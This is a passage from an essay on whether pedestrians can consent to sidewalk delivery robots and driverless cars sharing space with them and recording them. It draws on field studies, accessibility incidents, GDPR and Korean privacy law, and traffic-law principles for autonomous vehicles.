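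*Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined video of what people did with interviews that can help explain why. The researchers built a robot that looked like a delivery robot, secretly controlled it from a distance, and made it appear to get stuck at a puddle in three places on a Sydney university campus. When it stopped, a pair of lenses flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them could read a description of the robot's uncertainty and tell it whether to go on.

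The robot was out for 15.5 hours. Yu and colleagues count nine days, although the days they list for each place add up to eleven. Their foot traffic estimates imply that people walked past the robot about 13,000 times. Individuals or groups helped it 29 times.

The researchers also spoke to 21 people who had noticed the robot and moved on. Nine hadn't realised it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it needed help but left it alone, mostly because it was someone else's property or because they felt unqualified to step in. All 21 would have looked much the same on camera, and none of their reasons amounts to consent.

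The people who helped did so voluntarily, but some misunderstood what they were doing. Four said they wanted to help the robot learn, but a researcher was driving it. One compared the encounter to meeting a puppy, partly because looking through the lenses had brought them down to the robot's level. This supports Berzuk and colleagues' point that design can shape people's decisions, here after only a few seconds. The mistake did no harm, but a company could use the same design to get free labour.

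*Inconsequential Encounters*, Dobrosovestnova's (2025) doctoral thesis, examines help of this kind. In December 2021 she watched Starship's robots in Tallinn for an hour or two a day on four days, and she also analysed 194 social media posts. She saw five people help a robot. Three freed one from snow, one moved an e-scooter out of its way and one pressed the button at a crossing. The thesis describes how such help can look like care, work or needless dependence on people. Someone who frees a robot out of kindness hasn't agreed to help maintain it.

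She saw no bullying, but Tallinn may be an unusually friendly place for these robots, because the Estonians she interviewed took pride in their country's technology. People who post pictures of robots online are probably also fonder of them than the average pedestrian.

Behaviour is evidence of willingness only if unwilling people behave differently. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 walkers are willing to make way for a robot, and 95% of them step aside. The other 400 are unwilling but have no easy alternative, so 90% of them step aside too. Of the 930 people who step aside, 570 are willing. That is about 61%, barely more than the 60% an operator could have assumed without watching anyone.

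Observation is much better at showing how robots inconvenience or endanger passers-by than at showing whether they consent. Video can establish who had to stop, how long they waited and who nearly fell, regardless of what they were thinking.

### Accepting robots in general

Researchers have also tried asking people directly. Abrams, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Theoretical and Empirical Reflection on Technology Acceptance Models* that the usual models, which are meant to predict whether someone will use a product, are inadequate for unplanned and unsolicited encounters with delivery robots. They introduced the term "existence acceptance" for a bystander's passive approval of a robot's presence in a shared space.

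For *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) measured acceptance in an online survey of 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan. Participants saw a still image of a cleaning robot about a metre long, read a description of an encounter with it and were asked, "Would you accept autonomous cleaning robots in your city?" The average answer on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.74 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan.

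Zeng and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate cause and effect from survey answers. In both countries, trust and favourable social norms had the largest estimated positive effects on acceptance. But the researchers specified in advance that acceptance would be treated only as an effect, so the analysis couldn't show whether some people trust robots because they already accept them.

Scores like these are not consent, though an operator might present them that way. The question was about robots in the city, not about making way for one, and saying no would not have changed what happened to the respondents.

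Pedestrians can accept a robot's presence without agreeing on the terms for sharing space with it. *Encounters with a seemingly autonomous sidewalk delivery vehicle*, a thesis from Utrecht University, draws on 28 interviews with 46 pedestrians who had unexpectedly come across one on a footpath. Acceptance of the robot's presence was high and few felt threatened, but interviewees disagreed about who should have priority.

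Approval can also fade. John Roberts, who started the Chicago petition, told MyJoyOnline that he found the robots "kind of neat" when he first saw one. He began to change his mind when he and his family had to dodge another on a walk. If someone had surveyed him after the first encounter, he would probably have counted as a supporter.

### When stepping aside is hard

Some people can't easily make way for a robot. In *Lessons From My Standoff With an Autonomous Sidewalk Robot*, Ackerman (2019) describes crossing a busy four-lane street in Pittsburgh in a power wheelchair while a Starship robot sat motionless on the dropped kerb at the other side. The traffic light turned green while Ackerman was still in the road. The only way off the road was to climb the kerb next to the robot, which caused a painful jolt and could have left the wheelchair stuck halfway up.

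Ackerman made way for the robot, in a sense, but that wasn't consent, because the alternative was to stay in front of moving traffic. Ackerman's objection afterwards did get results, though most people who object to a robot can't count on the attention it received. Ackerman's angry tweets spread round the world, and the company and the university got in touch. The robots were back on campus four days later, under closer human supervision.

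On 13 September 2025, Mark Chaney-Gay, who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood when he collided with a Serve Robotics robot he was trying to overtake. He told CBS News that the robot followed him when he went right, then cut him off and braked when he went left (*West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision*, 2025). He wasn't hurt, but he said he would have fallen if he had been on crutches. Serve said the software meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way to them had instead put the robot in his path.

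The robot then came to a full stop. Serve considers this its fail-safe state, but a stationary robot kept Ackerman in the road. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites research by Bennett and colleagues that describes the same hazard for people with motor disabilities.

These incidents don't show how common the problem is. Tu reports in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* that complaints are infrequent in Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, according to the official in charge of the programme. That is encouraging, but people can complain only if they know whom to contact. Camron Bridgford, who worked on a trial of delivery robots in four cities, says that missing pavements, poor kerb ramps and bad maintenance were the biggest barriers. Robots can make those barriers worse, because a robot that stops on the only usable ramp leaves a wheelchair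 user with no way up.

An average can hide how unevenly a robot delays people. If a robot delays 99 walkers by two seconds each and one wheelchair user by three minutes, the average delay is less than four seconds. An operator could truthfully publish that figure without revealing the wheelchair user's three-minute delay.

Children often approach robots eagerly. Pelikan and colleagues filmed young children inspecting a robot and blocking its path, and Dobrosovestnova photographed a girl running after one in the snow. A child can choose to wave at a robot, but she may not realise that a 35-kilogram machine could suddenly start moving. Explaining the risk may not help much. Berzuk and colleagues cite research in which children regarded robots as friends and told them secrets they wouldn't have told an adult.

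A nearby parent can call an excited child back or let her look. If no parent is close enough to decide, the robot should stay still when she gets excited rather than take her excitement as permission to come closer.

The law tends to treat vulnerability as a fixed status, which a person either has or lacks. The researchers Daniella DiPaola and Ryan Calo, cited by Berzuk and colleagues, argue instead that vulnerability changes with circumstances and that design can deliberately influence it. Their view fits the street well, since Ackerman was managing the crossing without difficulty until a robot stopped in the wrong place.

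### How researchers ask

Researchers who put robots in public usually have to explain to an ethics committee how they will treat people, so their practice suggests what careful operators could do. They normally ask people to consent to an interview, but not to the encounter itself. Yu and colleagues wanted to see spontaneous reactions, so they approached people after they had dealt with the robot. Dobrosovestnova got at least oral consent from the people she interviewed, though not all of them signed a form.

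*A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from researchers with long experience of these deployments. Its 48 topics cover the robot, the people who meet it and the public site, before, during and after the deployment. It advises researchers to plan consent early, get approval from whoever runs the site and tell the public what is happening. It also advises them to move signs that people can't see, prepare answers to common questions and give people a way to contact them, for example to have their data removed.

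This is good practice, and many companies could copy it. But it deals better with data than with the physical encounter, because deleting someone's data the next day doesn't undo the fright she got when the robot came round the corner.

A trial in a British church came closer to offering a real choice. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes a talking robot head that was set up for three days to survey visitors and answer questions about the building. Consent forms would have made the conversations unnatural, so the researchers put a large information sign next to the robot. Some visitors read the sign and left without talking to it. One person, who happily used ChatGPT in private, didn't want to be seen using AI in public. Another worried that the robot would disturb the quiet.

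These people could refuse easily because the robot stayed where it was, but Blair and colleagues think their sign was too technical. The robot also started talking when a person looked at it, though some visitors only stared at it and walked off. Someone who stands in front of a robot to read about it can look much like someone who wants a conversation. A delivery robot poses a further problem because it reaches people before they have had time to read anything.

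### Making refusal possible

Better signals would help people know what a robot is about to do, but only if people understand the signals. Yu and colleagues added a waving flag to their robot and later a beep. Two of the people who walked on took the flag for a greeting, and three thought the beep was just meant to get their attention or warn them not to bump into the robot.

Markings on the ground may be clearer, since people can see them before the robot arrives. In *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves describe coloured dots that show the path of a self-driving shuttle bus, and painted waiting areas for delivery robots outside Finnish supermarkets. Such markings could help a walker who dislikes robots to avoid them, but the markings give no choice to someone who has only one usable route.

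The same research includes a simpler solution. Shuttle buses near a school kept blocking the road while parents were dropping off their children, so the operators started the service after the morning rush. This removed the delay, so nobody had to consent to it.

Similarly, if a robot yields by default and leaves people's path free, they have little to consent to. But yielding has to involve more than stopping. The robot should never wait on a dropped kerb, should enter a narrow stretch only when it can get all the way through, and should brake gently when someone is walking behind it. Deliveries would take longer, but the delay would fall on the customer and the operator instead of the people on the pavement.

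People still need a better way to refuse to share space with a robot. At present the surest way is to stand in front of it, which Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, had been doing in Philadelphia for months. On 14 October 2026, police told her to step aside and let a robot finish its delivery. She refused, and they arrested her for disorderly conduct, a charge she plans to contest (Hunt, 2026, *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months*). In an interview quoted in Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*, she said she had believed she had "more rights than the robot did".

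Marvin refused to let a robot come near her, but she also objects to the loss of delivery jobs and to the cameras, and she thinks robots have no place on pavements. A person can refuse on her own behalf to let a robot touch or crowd her, and the robot can respect that by keeping away, but her refusal can't settle whether robots may use the street at all.

A recognised gesture could distinguish refusing to have a robot nearby from refusing to let it pass. For example, a raised palm might mean "keep away from me", and the robot would then stop, back off if it was in the way and pass only where there was plenty of room. The gesture wouldn't entitle anyone to hold up a delivery for 15 minutes. Studies of such a gesture on real streets are hard to find, so it is unclear whether people would learn it or robots would detect it reliably.

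It would also make people's behaviour more informative. In the earlier example, suppose that only 20% of the unwilling walkers stepped aside without objecting, because the rest used the gesture. Of the 650 people who stepped aside, 80 would then be unwilling, so the willing share would be 88% instead of 61%. The operator still couldn't treat a missing gesture as consent, because some of those 80 might never have heard of the gesture.

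The people who most need to refuse a robot may find it hardest to do so by raising a flat palm. A blind pedestrian may not know that a robot is there, and someone with cerebral palsy may be unable to raise a hand in time. Children would probably turn the gesture into a game. A spoken "stop" should therefore work as well, and the robot should keep its distance from anyone who can't easily move, without waiting for them to object.

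## Whether passers-by can consent to being recorded

Someone who tells a delivery robot to go ahead hasn't agreed to let its operator keep a video of her. Research on robots often treats permission to pass and permission to record as the same. The legal scholar Mona Naomi Lintvedt argues in *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024) that roboticists use "consent" and "informed consent" interchangeably and concentrate on informational privacy, or control over what others know about a person. Because a robot has a body, it also intrudes on "physical" privacy, and agreeing to one kind of intrusion doesn't cover the other.

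Lintvedt doubts that people can validly consent to AI-driven robots, because the robots' capabilities are so hard to understand. She is mainly concerned with health and care, where patients can at least ask questions first, which passers-by have no chance to do.

In an earlier talk, *Deconstructing consent in human-robot interaction* (2022), Lintvedt asked "Consent from whom; how; and to what?" On the narrow pavement, consent would have to come from everyone in view, including people at their windows. What they would be consenting to is harder to specify, because "recording" covers several steps.

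| Step | What the operator has afterwards | Needed to avoid hitting her now? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Nothing, if the software discards the image at once | Yes |
| Keeping | A video that shows her face | No |
| Identifying | Her name, or a match with earlier videos | No |
| Reusing | A training example, an advertisement or police evidence | No |

Hardly anyone could reasonably object to robots detecting passers-by, since a robot that can't see people will run into them. But an operator who says its robots need cameras for safety has justified only detecting people, not recording them.

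A passer-by can see the camera but can't tell whether anything is stored. After the robot has gone, the operator can put the footage to uses that nobody had thought of when she walked past. Turning her face away wouldn't fully protect her either, because a microphone could still record her voice. In *Under the Robot's Gaze* (2024), Lintvedt points out that robots' "gaze" involves more senses than sight.

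### Footage that reached the police

In February 2023, two men tried to steal a Serve Robotics delivery robot in Hollywood. 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD* draws on emails between the company and the Los Angeles Police Department. In March, the employee who had been remotely driving the robot emailed its video to an officer. Serve uploaded footage again in July, after the police issued a subpoena. The men were convicted. 404 Media describes the March email as proactive, but Serve's spokesperson said the police had asked for the video.

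The two thieves had little reason to object to being filmed by the robot they were stealing, but filming everyone else on the street is more troubling. Serve's privacy policy dated from 2021 and dealt with customers, mentioning video only as something that users might post. Even a pedestrian who had read it wouldn't have learned how long the company kept footage of her.

*Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted “Bot-Napping”* (Quintana, 2023) reports that the LAPD said it receives delivery-robot footage only when the robot company is the victim of a crime. This limit does not apply to driverless cars. According to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*, the department obtained Waymo video of a human-driven car hitting a pedestrian and driving off, then posted it on YouTube and asked the public to help identify the driver.

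Requiring the driver's consent for that would be absurd, and the injured pedestrian probably wanted the police to have the video. As with the borrowed mug that saves a life, something other than consent justifies giving it to them. But nobody knows in advance which footage will show a crime, so the same argument could justify keeping all of it. In NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, sees the danger in "blanket, indiscriminate accumulation of identifiable data" for unspecified future purposes.

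Footage may also change people's behaviour even if nobody uses it. During the 2025 protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, demonstrators vandalised Waymo cars, apparently because they feared that the police would get the cars' footage. NPR says there is no evidence that the police got it. Someone with the same fear could have stayed at home.

Waymo says it will challenge or reject police requests that lack a valid legal process, such as a warrant, according to Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops*. This is a safeguard against speculative searches, but a judge who signs a warrant is deciding whether the police have good enough grounds, and the bystanders in the video have no say in that decision.

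### Consent and objection in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to footage from a company's robots when someone in it is identifiable, even if the operator doesn't know that person's name.

1. The operator needs a legal ground for filming. The GDPR lists six, and consent is only one of them.
2. If the operator chooses consent, it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person has to make a statement or take some clear action, so silence and inactivity don't count. The operator must be able to prove that she consented, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing.
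3. If it can't meet those conditions, it will usually turn to "legitimate interests". It then needs a genuine interest, the filming must be necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people filmed must not outweigh it. Children's interests deserve particular weight.
4. Whichever of these grounds it uses, it must tell people who is filming, for what purpose and what rights they have. It may keep the footage only as long as the purpose requires, and it can't freely switch to an incompatible purpose later.
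5. Where it relies on legitimate interests, people may object for reasons to do with their own situation. The operator must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds that override the objection, or needs the data for a legal claim.

A pedestrian who passes a robot on a narrow pavement meets none of the conditions for consent just by walking there. The requirement to prove consent is also a reason not to ask her, because the company would need to record who she was to show later that she had agreed.

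Legitimate interests fit better than consent as a legal basis, but they don't justify everything. Detecting a passing child is easy to justify. Keeping a clear image of her face for months is harder to justify if a blurred one would do, and using her face in an advertisement would surely be unjustified.

The right to object is weaker than the power to refuse consent. Suppose a woman is hiding from a violent former partner and doesn't want footage of her street to show where she lives. She has a strong objection, but she has to find out which company filmed her, contact it and explain herself. By then the company has had the footage for some time. If the company had to ask for her consent, she could refuse before it filmed her, without giving a reason.

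In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment that would expressly let companies rely on legitimate interests when they develop AI, subject to an unconditional right to object. A passer-by could then object without giving a reason, but would still have to find out which company to contact.

### Silence under South Korea's rule

South Korea has a rule specifically for moving cameras. Article 25-2 of its Personal Information Protection Act dates from 2023 and covers driverless cars, robots, drones and body cameras used for work, according to *PIPC Publishes New Guideline* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm Yulchon.

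South Korea's *Personal Information Protection Act*, in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's official translation, bans filming identifiable people in public places, with some exceptions. Filming is allowed when the Act's general grounds for collecting data apply. It is also allowed when a person "fails to express his or her intention to refuse", provided that the operator has clearly indicated the filming, that it is unlikely to infringe the person's rights unduly and that it stays within reasonable limits. The government can add similar exceptions by decree. The Act forbids filming in places such as toilets and changing rooms, except for rescues.

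Korea does allow signalled filming of people who haven't refused, as reported, but only within reasonable limits. A refusal doesn't always rule out filming. Shin & Kim's *직장 내 CCTV 설치 및 운영에 관한 유의사항* (2023), a law firm's note on workplace cameras, explains that the general grounds include consent but also a company's legitimate interests where these clearly override the person's rights. An operator whose robot films a woman holding up her hand to refuse could try to rely on that second ground.

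The structure of the article also shows that the law permits filming people who don't refuse without treating their silence as consent. Consent is already one of the general grounds, so the exception for these people must be something else. Chambers' *Second Major Amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act* says the exception is meant to spare operators the difficulty of getting opt-in consent from large numbers of strangers.

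An operator might still argue that the silence amounts to tacit consent in the moral sense. Korean law does more than most to meet Simmons's conditions, since people must be notified and may refuse, but they don't have enough time to do so. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian approach each other, each moving at 5 kilometres an hour, so the gap closes by about 2.8 metres a second. If the robot's camera captures a recognisable face at 15 metres and she can read its sign at 5 metres, it films her for about 3.6 seconds before she can read the sign. She then has about 1.8 seconds to read it, decide and refuse before they meet.

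A passer-by also needs to know how to refuse. Chambers doubts whether people will be able to express a refusal adequately, and the article specifies no gesture or word for doing so. The child on the narrow pavement may be unable to read the sign. The operator can't infer what she wants from her failure to refuse, though the operator might still have good reasons to film the gap while she is in it.

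### Footage as training data

A person who doesn't mind a robot filming her so it can steer may well object to its operator using her face to train new software. In Korea, the rules on this changed twice in 2026.

In its 2024 guide, the regulator told companies to blur faces or otherwise disguise people before training AI on footage from public places, unless they had a special exemption (Asia Business Daily's *To Use Videos Filmed by Autonomous Vehicles and Robots for AI*). By January 2026, 27 companies had permission to use original footage for driverless cars, robots and similar AI (Dong-Ilbo's *얼굴 가리니 인식 못하는 AI…개인정보위, 자율주행 데이터 규제 손본다*, 2026). The companies argued that blurring destroys information about faces, gaze and small movements that helps software react when a pedestrian does something unexpected.

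Since 18 June, a revised law on driverless cars has allowed the companies developing them to train on unblurred footage. According to 정's *자율주행 AI 원본 데이터 활용 열린다…18일부터 특례 시행*, the transport ministry found that original images raised average precision, a standard score for how well software detects objects, by up to 17.6%, from 31.2 to 36.7. Companies need an internal plan for managing the footage and face fines if they use it for anything other than developing the technology. They must also secure and destroy it, according to GCA Global's *Korea Updates Video Information Management Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

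Then, on 20 August, the National Assembly passed a broader amendment on AI development. It lets companies reuse lawfully collected personal data if the regulator approves and they take extra precautions (PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026)). The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation. Shin & Kim explained in May that the proposed provisions could override the Act's usual limits on using data beyond its original purpose.

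Taken together, these rules could allow footage of a pedestrian to be used in training because she did not refuse to be filmed within 1.8 seconds. Her silence makes the filming lawful. The footage is then presumably "lawfully collected", so the regulator may later approve its use in training without anyone having to ask her. A critic in IAPP's *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* objects that the amendment moves the decision to the regulator and asks who will supervise the regulator. For the pedestrian, the regulator might at least be a better judge than the operator, which has a stake in the answer.

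The safety argument is a serious one because better detection protects pedestrians themselves. A pedestrian behind a veil of ignorance might accept some use of her image in return for a car that notices her. But a higher detection score with unblurred images doesn't show that companies need the faces of everyone their robots meet. Companies could pay volunteers to walk, stumble and change direction in front of a robot, with real consent, and use unblurred street footage only for situations that volunteers can't reproduce.

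### What people want from the camera

Bystanders' views on robot cameras are less well studied than users' views. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, a website that draws on a literature review and focus groups, lists invasion of bystanders' privacy as one of the main concerns. Some focus-group participants doubted that nursing-home residents could give informed consent to data collection. These findings show what worries people, but not how many are worried or what would satisfy them.

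*Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* reports an online experiment in which 200 people each watched four videos, about two minutes long, of a robot assisting a human coach. They imagined being the user, a client whose activity tracker had sent the robot data about her exercise and a probable sexual encounter. In two of the videos the robot explained beforehand what it had inferred, and in two it asked permission before sharing anything with the coach. Participants rated privacy and trust significantly higher when the robot asked permission. Explaining had no significant effect on the privacy ratings.

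If bystanders react as the viewers did, a sign that says "filming in progress" won't reassure them unless it comes with a way to refuse. Bystanders could easily react differently, though, because the viewers imagined a client who had already agreed to let the robot see her data, and few pavement videos are as intimate as that data. The experiment also used only four of the eight possible combinations of its three features, so it can't fully separate the effect of explaining from the interaction between the other two features.

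When the robot asked, the client in the video chose to share everything, so the coach heard the same information as in the other videos. People still rated the robot as more respectful of privacy because it had asked.

Research on camera glasses is closer to the passer-by's situation. In 2014, Tamara Denning, Zakariya Dehlawi and Tadayoshi Kohno published interviews with 31 bystanders to augmented-reality glasses, conducted over 12 sessions in cafés. Most were indifferent or negative. They were interested in being asked for permission and in devices that could block recording, and their answers depended partly on what they were doing. Thirty-one café customers can't represent a whole city, and glasses, unlike a delivery robot's cameras, follow their wearer's gaze. But if the same person minds being filmed at some times and not at others, a single standing preference would represent her poorly.

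### Lights, signs, blurring and deletion

Under Korea's implementing decree, operators can signal filming with light, sound, signs, written notices or announcements, and drone operators can post a notice on a government website when nothing else is practicable (Prighter's *Indication of Photographing with Mobile Visual Data Processing Devices*). The regulator's guide recommends marking the front and both sides of a driverless car with a notice that it is filming and the operator's name. The name is probably the most useful part, because without it nobody can object or ask for deletion later.

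People notice a light sooner than they can read text, but a light carries less information. It can't show whether a camera only detects people or also sends footage to a training centre. A code that pedestrians scan with their phones can link to a full explanation, but they have to stop beside the robot to scan it, and by then it has recorded them at close range. Blind pedestrians would miss the light, the text and the code, and a robot that told everyone aloud that it was filming would soon become hard to tolerate.

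Blurring protects people who never notice the robot. It works best when the robot does it before sending any images, because a company that blurs them later still holds the originals for a while. Lintvedt warns against assuming that such techniques are harmless. In *Thermal Imaging in Robotics as a Privacy Enhancing or Privacy Invasive Measure?*, she notes that some roboticists choose heat cameras to conceal individuals, and asks whether the cameras invade privacy in another way.

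Blurring also has to work in every frame. Suppose the software misses a face in 1% of frames and that the misses are independent. In a one-second clip of 30 frames, the chance that it blurs the face every time is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so roughly one person in four would be recognisable somewhere in the clip. Software can miss fewer faces by using adjacent frames to fill the gaps. Even if it blurred every face, neighbours could probably recognise the wheelchair user from her chair, her route and the time of day.

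An unsolved burglary in San Francisco shows that these measures can have real effects. In January 2026, a thief took only some clothes from a yoga studio and left in a Waymo. *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (Jacobs) reports that when police filed a warrant in April, the video from inside the car no longer existed and the company had blurred the faces in the street footage. The detective was disappointed, but the outcome was good for people who had been walking past the studio.

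The case also shows that outsiders can check little about how long operators keep footage. The exterior video still existed about three months after the burglary, but Waymo hasn't said how long it keeps footage. Serve said only that it deleted video "regularly" unless there were safety or security concerns. An operator that wants credit for deleting footage should publish the number of days it keeps it, along with any exceptions.

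### Recognising someone who has opted out

Suppose a city sets up a register for people who don't want robots to keep footage of them. A robot then has to find out whether each person it encounters is on the list. If it does this by face recognition, people who object to being identified must first provide images of their faces, and the robot must check everyone else's face too.

For example, if a fleet sees 10,000 people in a day and 100 of them are on the register, software that recognises 95% of those 100 but wrongly matches 1% of everyone else would blur 95 objectors, miss five, and blur 99 people who had never asked. It would also have to scan the faces of the 9,900 people who are not on the register. The GDPR treats such scanning more strictly than ordinary video, because data that uniquely identify someone by their face belong to a special category. Processing them generally requires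 explicit consent, which few of the 9,900 would have given, or another narrow exception.

Under the GDPR, an operator that doesn't need to know who people are needn't collect extra information about them just to comply with the regulation. Operators therefore can't present face recognition as a legal duty, but they still need a way to determine whom to leave out of a recording.

A visible tag would avoid the need for a register. The robot could blur anyone wearing a badge with an agreed pattern, without learning their name. But wearers would have to remember the badge every day, and everyone on the street could see that they objected to cameras. A radio tag would be more discreet, but every tag would have to send the same signal. If each had its own number, an operator could use it to track the wearer around the city.

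A passer-by can refuse recording with a gesture, which requires no equipment, and the robot can delete the clip without keeping any record of her. This suits people who mind being recorded only sometimes, like some of the café customers. However, it doesn't help someone who hasn't seen the robot, and a passer-by has to repeat the gesture for each new robot. The gesture should also be distinct from one that means "keep away from me", since a person may be happy for a robot to roll past her but not want it to keep her picture.

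The simplest solution is to treat everyone as if they had opted out. Software can detect a face without identifying it, so a robot that blurs every face before storing anything doesn't need to recognise the people who object. The operator can then ask for consent from the few people whose unblurred faces it wants. Someone who poses with a humanoid outside a shop, for example, has time to read a short explanation and agree, and can decline without having to avoid the robot.

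Requests for deletion can work in much the same way. A woman who wants her footage removed could give the place, the approximate time and perhaps a description of her coat, and an employee could delete that whole stretch of video, including the footage of other people. If she had to send a photograph so that software could search the whole archive for her face, the company would know more about her than it did before her request.

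## Law and public permission as the agreement

No operator can ask every pedestrian beforehand whether its robots may come near her, but a legislature or city council can decide for everyone on a street. Unlike the agreements that software simulates, this is a real agreement, with a text, a date and a public record of who voted for it. Much of the agreement for driverless cars may already exist in traffic law, while cities are mostly having to write the one for pavement robots now.

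### Driving law as a social contract

In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues from Ford and Stanford University, including the engineer Chris Gerdes, argue that American society has already settled how a driverless car should treat other people. They regard the traffic code, and the court decisions and legal principles around it, as a social contract for driving.

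The court decisions matter because following the code alone would sometimes cause serious harm. Texas law requires drivers to stay in a single lane as nearly as practical, but the state's highest criminal court explained in 2016 that a driver may leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed into it. In a Californian case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The general principle is the necessity defence, which excuses someone for breaking a rule if that was the only reasonable way to avoid a greater and imminent harm.

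From this body of law, D'Amato and colleagues derive three rules, in order of priority:

1. The car keeps its duty of care to every road user. It may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
2. The car actively avoids harm. It may break the traffic code if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, and obeying the code would lead to greater harm.
3. Otherwise, the car follows the traffic code. It keeps to the speed limit even if the human drivers around it don't. Where the code calls for judgement, it may do what keeps traffic moving if the risk is reasonable, such as crossing the centre line to get round a double-parked van.

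To make the first rule usable, they turn the duty of care into a distance. The car is surrounded by an invisible envelope, whose size depends on the car's speed, the road surface and what other people are likely to do if they behave reasonably. The car must not plan a route that brings anyone new inside the envelope. A second, much smaller envelope marks the point at which a collision is imminent.

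### When a pedestrian steps out

In their main example, a pedestrian suddenly steps into the car's lane on a two-lane road divided by a double yellow line, and the car can't brake in time. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line, passes her and returns to its lane. If another vehicle is coming, swerving would bring that vehicle inside the envelope, so the first rule forbids it. The car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can, steers as far as the lane allows, and may still hit her.

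How hard the car hits the pedestrian depends mostly on how fast it was going before she stepped out. Suppose it is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when she steps out 10 metres ahead. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 8 metres per second each second, it hits her at about 32 kilometres an hour. If it had been travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, it would have stopped just short of her. The ordinary duty to drive at a reasonable speed can therefore protect her more than any rule about emergencies.

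In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes defends staying in the lane because a car should resolve a conflict with the person who caused the conflict, without involving anyone else. The oncoming driver has followed the rules and is entitled to expect others to do the same. Gerdes adds that a car can't predict the outcome of a collision, so software meant to trade one person's injuries against another's would be relying on guesswork.

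That is a good reason not to swerve into someone, but the rule also forbids swerves that enter the envelope without causing a collision. Even if the swerve would only force the other driver to brake hard, the car has to stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian. A person who didn't know whether she would be the pedestrian or the other driver would surely accept an occasional fright as the driver to avoid being hit as the pedestrian. Leben's algorithm, which protects whoever has the worst chance of survival, would probably swerve.

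D'Amato and colleagues partly anticipate this, warning that too large an envelope can rule out manoeuvres that would have avoided a collision. But then whether a pedestrian is hit may depend on the exact size of the envelope, which engineers choose and no legislature has voted on. It is also odd to tell a five-year-old's parents that their child "created" the conflict by running after a ball.

They go further and claim that, on a social contract view, ethics requires the car only to follow the duties defined by law. Few contract theorists would accept that. Rawls and Scanlon would ask whether people could accept the law itself, and a badly drafted traffic code might fail that test.

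Still, the public has some control over driverless cars that obey the traffic code, because pedestrians who can't negotiate with a car can vote for the people who write its rules. If every driverless car keeps to the speed limit, a city can slow them all by lowering the limit, whereas human drivers may ignore the new signs. D'Amato and colleagues also want developers who think a rule is pointless to raise it with regulators instead of programming the car to ignore it.

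### What pavement law lacks

Much less law covers pavements than roads. Moe and Andrews say that existing right-of-way law assumes everyone is either a human or a machine operated by one, and that it does not cover how a robot should yield or show that it is yielding. There are rules on disabled access and food cart permits, as well as the general law of negligence. But arguments over who goes first through a gap hardly ever reach court, so few decisions fill in the details. Even on the roads, as D'Amato and colleagues point out, only a tiny share of traffic violations reaches an appeal court.

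Lawmakers have not agreed on how to classify delivery robots. More than 20 American states class them as pedestrians, according to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*. The classification affects whether a robot must yield to people on the pavement. The model code on which states base their traffic laws gives drivers that duty, so a robot classed as a vehicle has it too. A robot classed as a pedestrian has the same standing as a wheelchair user unless the state adds a separate duty to yield, as Pennsylvania does.

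A British transport minister has taken nearly the opposite view. In *Lord Hendy to Baroness Boycott on pavement robots*, he writes that such a robot is likely to be a "mechanically propelled vehicle" in law and may be a motor vehicle, in which case motor vehicle laws would apply to it even on the pavement. No court has tested this.

Borrowing the three driving rules wouldn't fill the gap. Suppose the delivery robot is in the narrow stretch of pavement, with the wheelchair user in front of it and two walkers close behind. Backing out would bring the walkers inside its envelope, so the first rule forbids it. The second rule doesn't apply because no collision is imminent, and there is no pavement code for the third rule to enforce, so the robot stays where it is and the wheelchair user is stuck.

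The driving rules give this result because they are mainly about not hitting people, while many conflicts on a pavement are about making room. A better model is the traffic code's general ban on stopping in an intersection or on a pedestrian crossing. A pavement code could similarly forbid stopping on narrow stretches.

### Permission from a city

Where existing law does not cover robots in public spaces, a public body can grant or refuse permission. American cities have done this in very different ways, especially in what happens if officials take no further action.

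| Place | Who had a say | If officials do nothing further |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Disability bodies, a walking group, residents and dozens of children | No trial starts |
| Chicago | The city council, and later the residents of one ward | The pilot ends in May 2027 |
| Glendale, California | The city council | The pilot ends after a year |
| Miami-Dade County, Florida | County commissioners | Robots keep running under state law |

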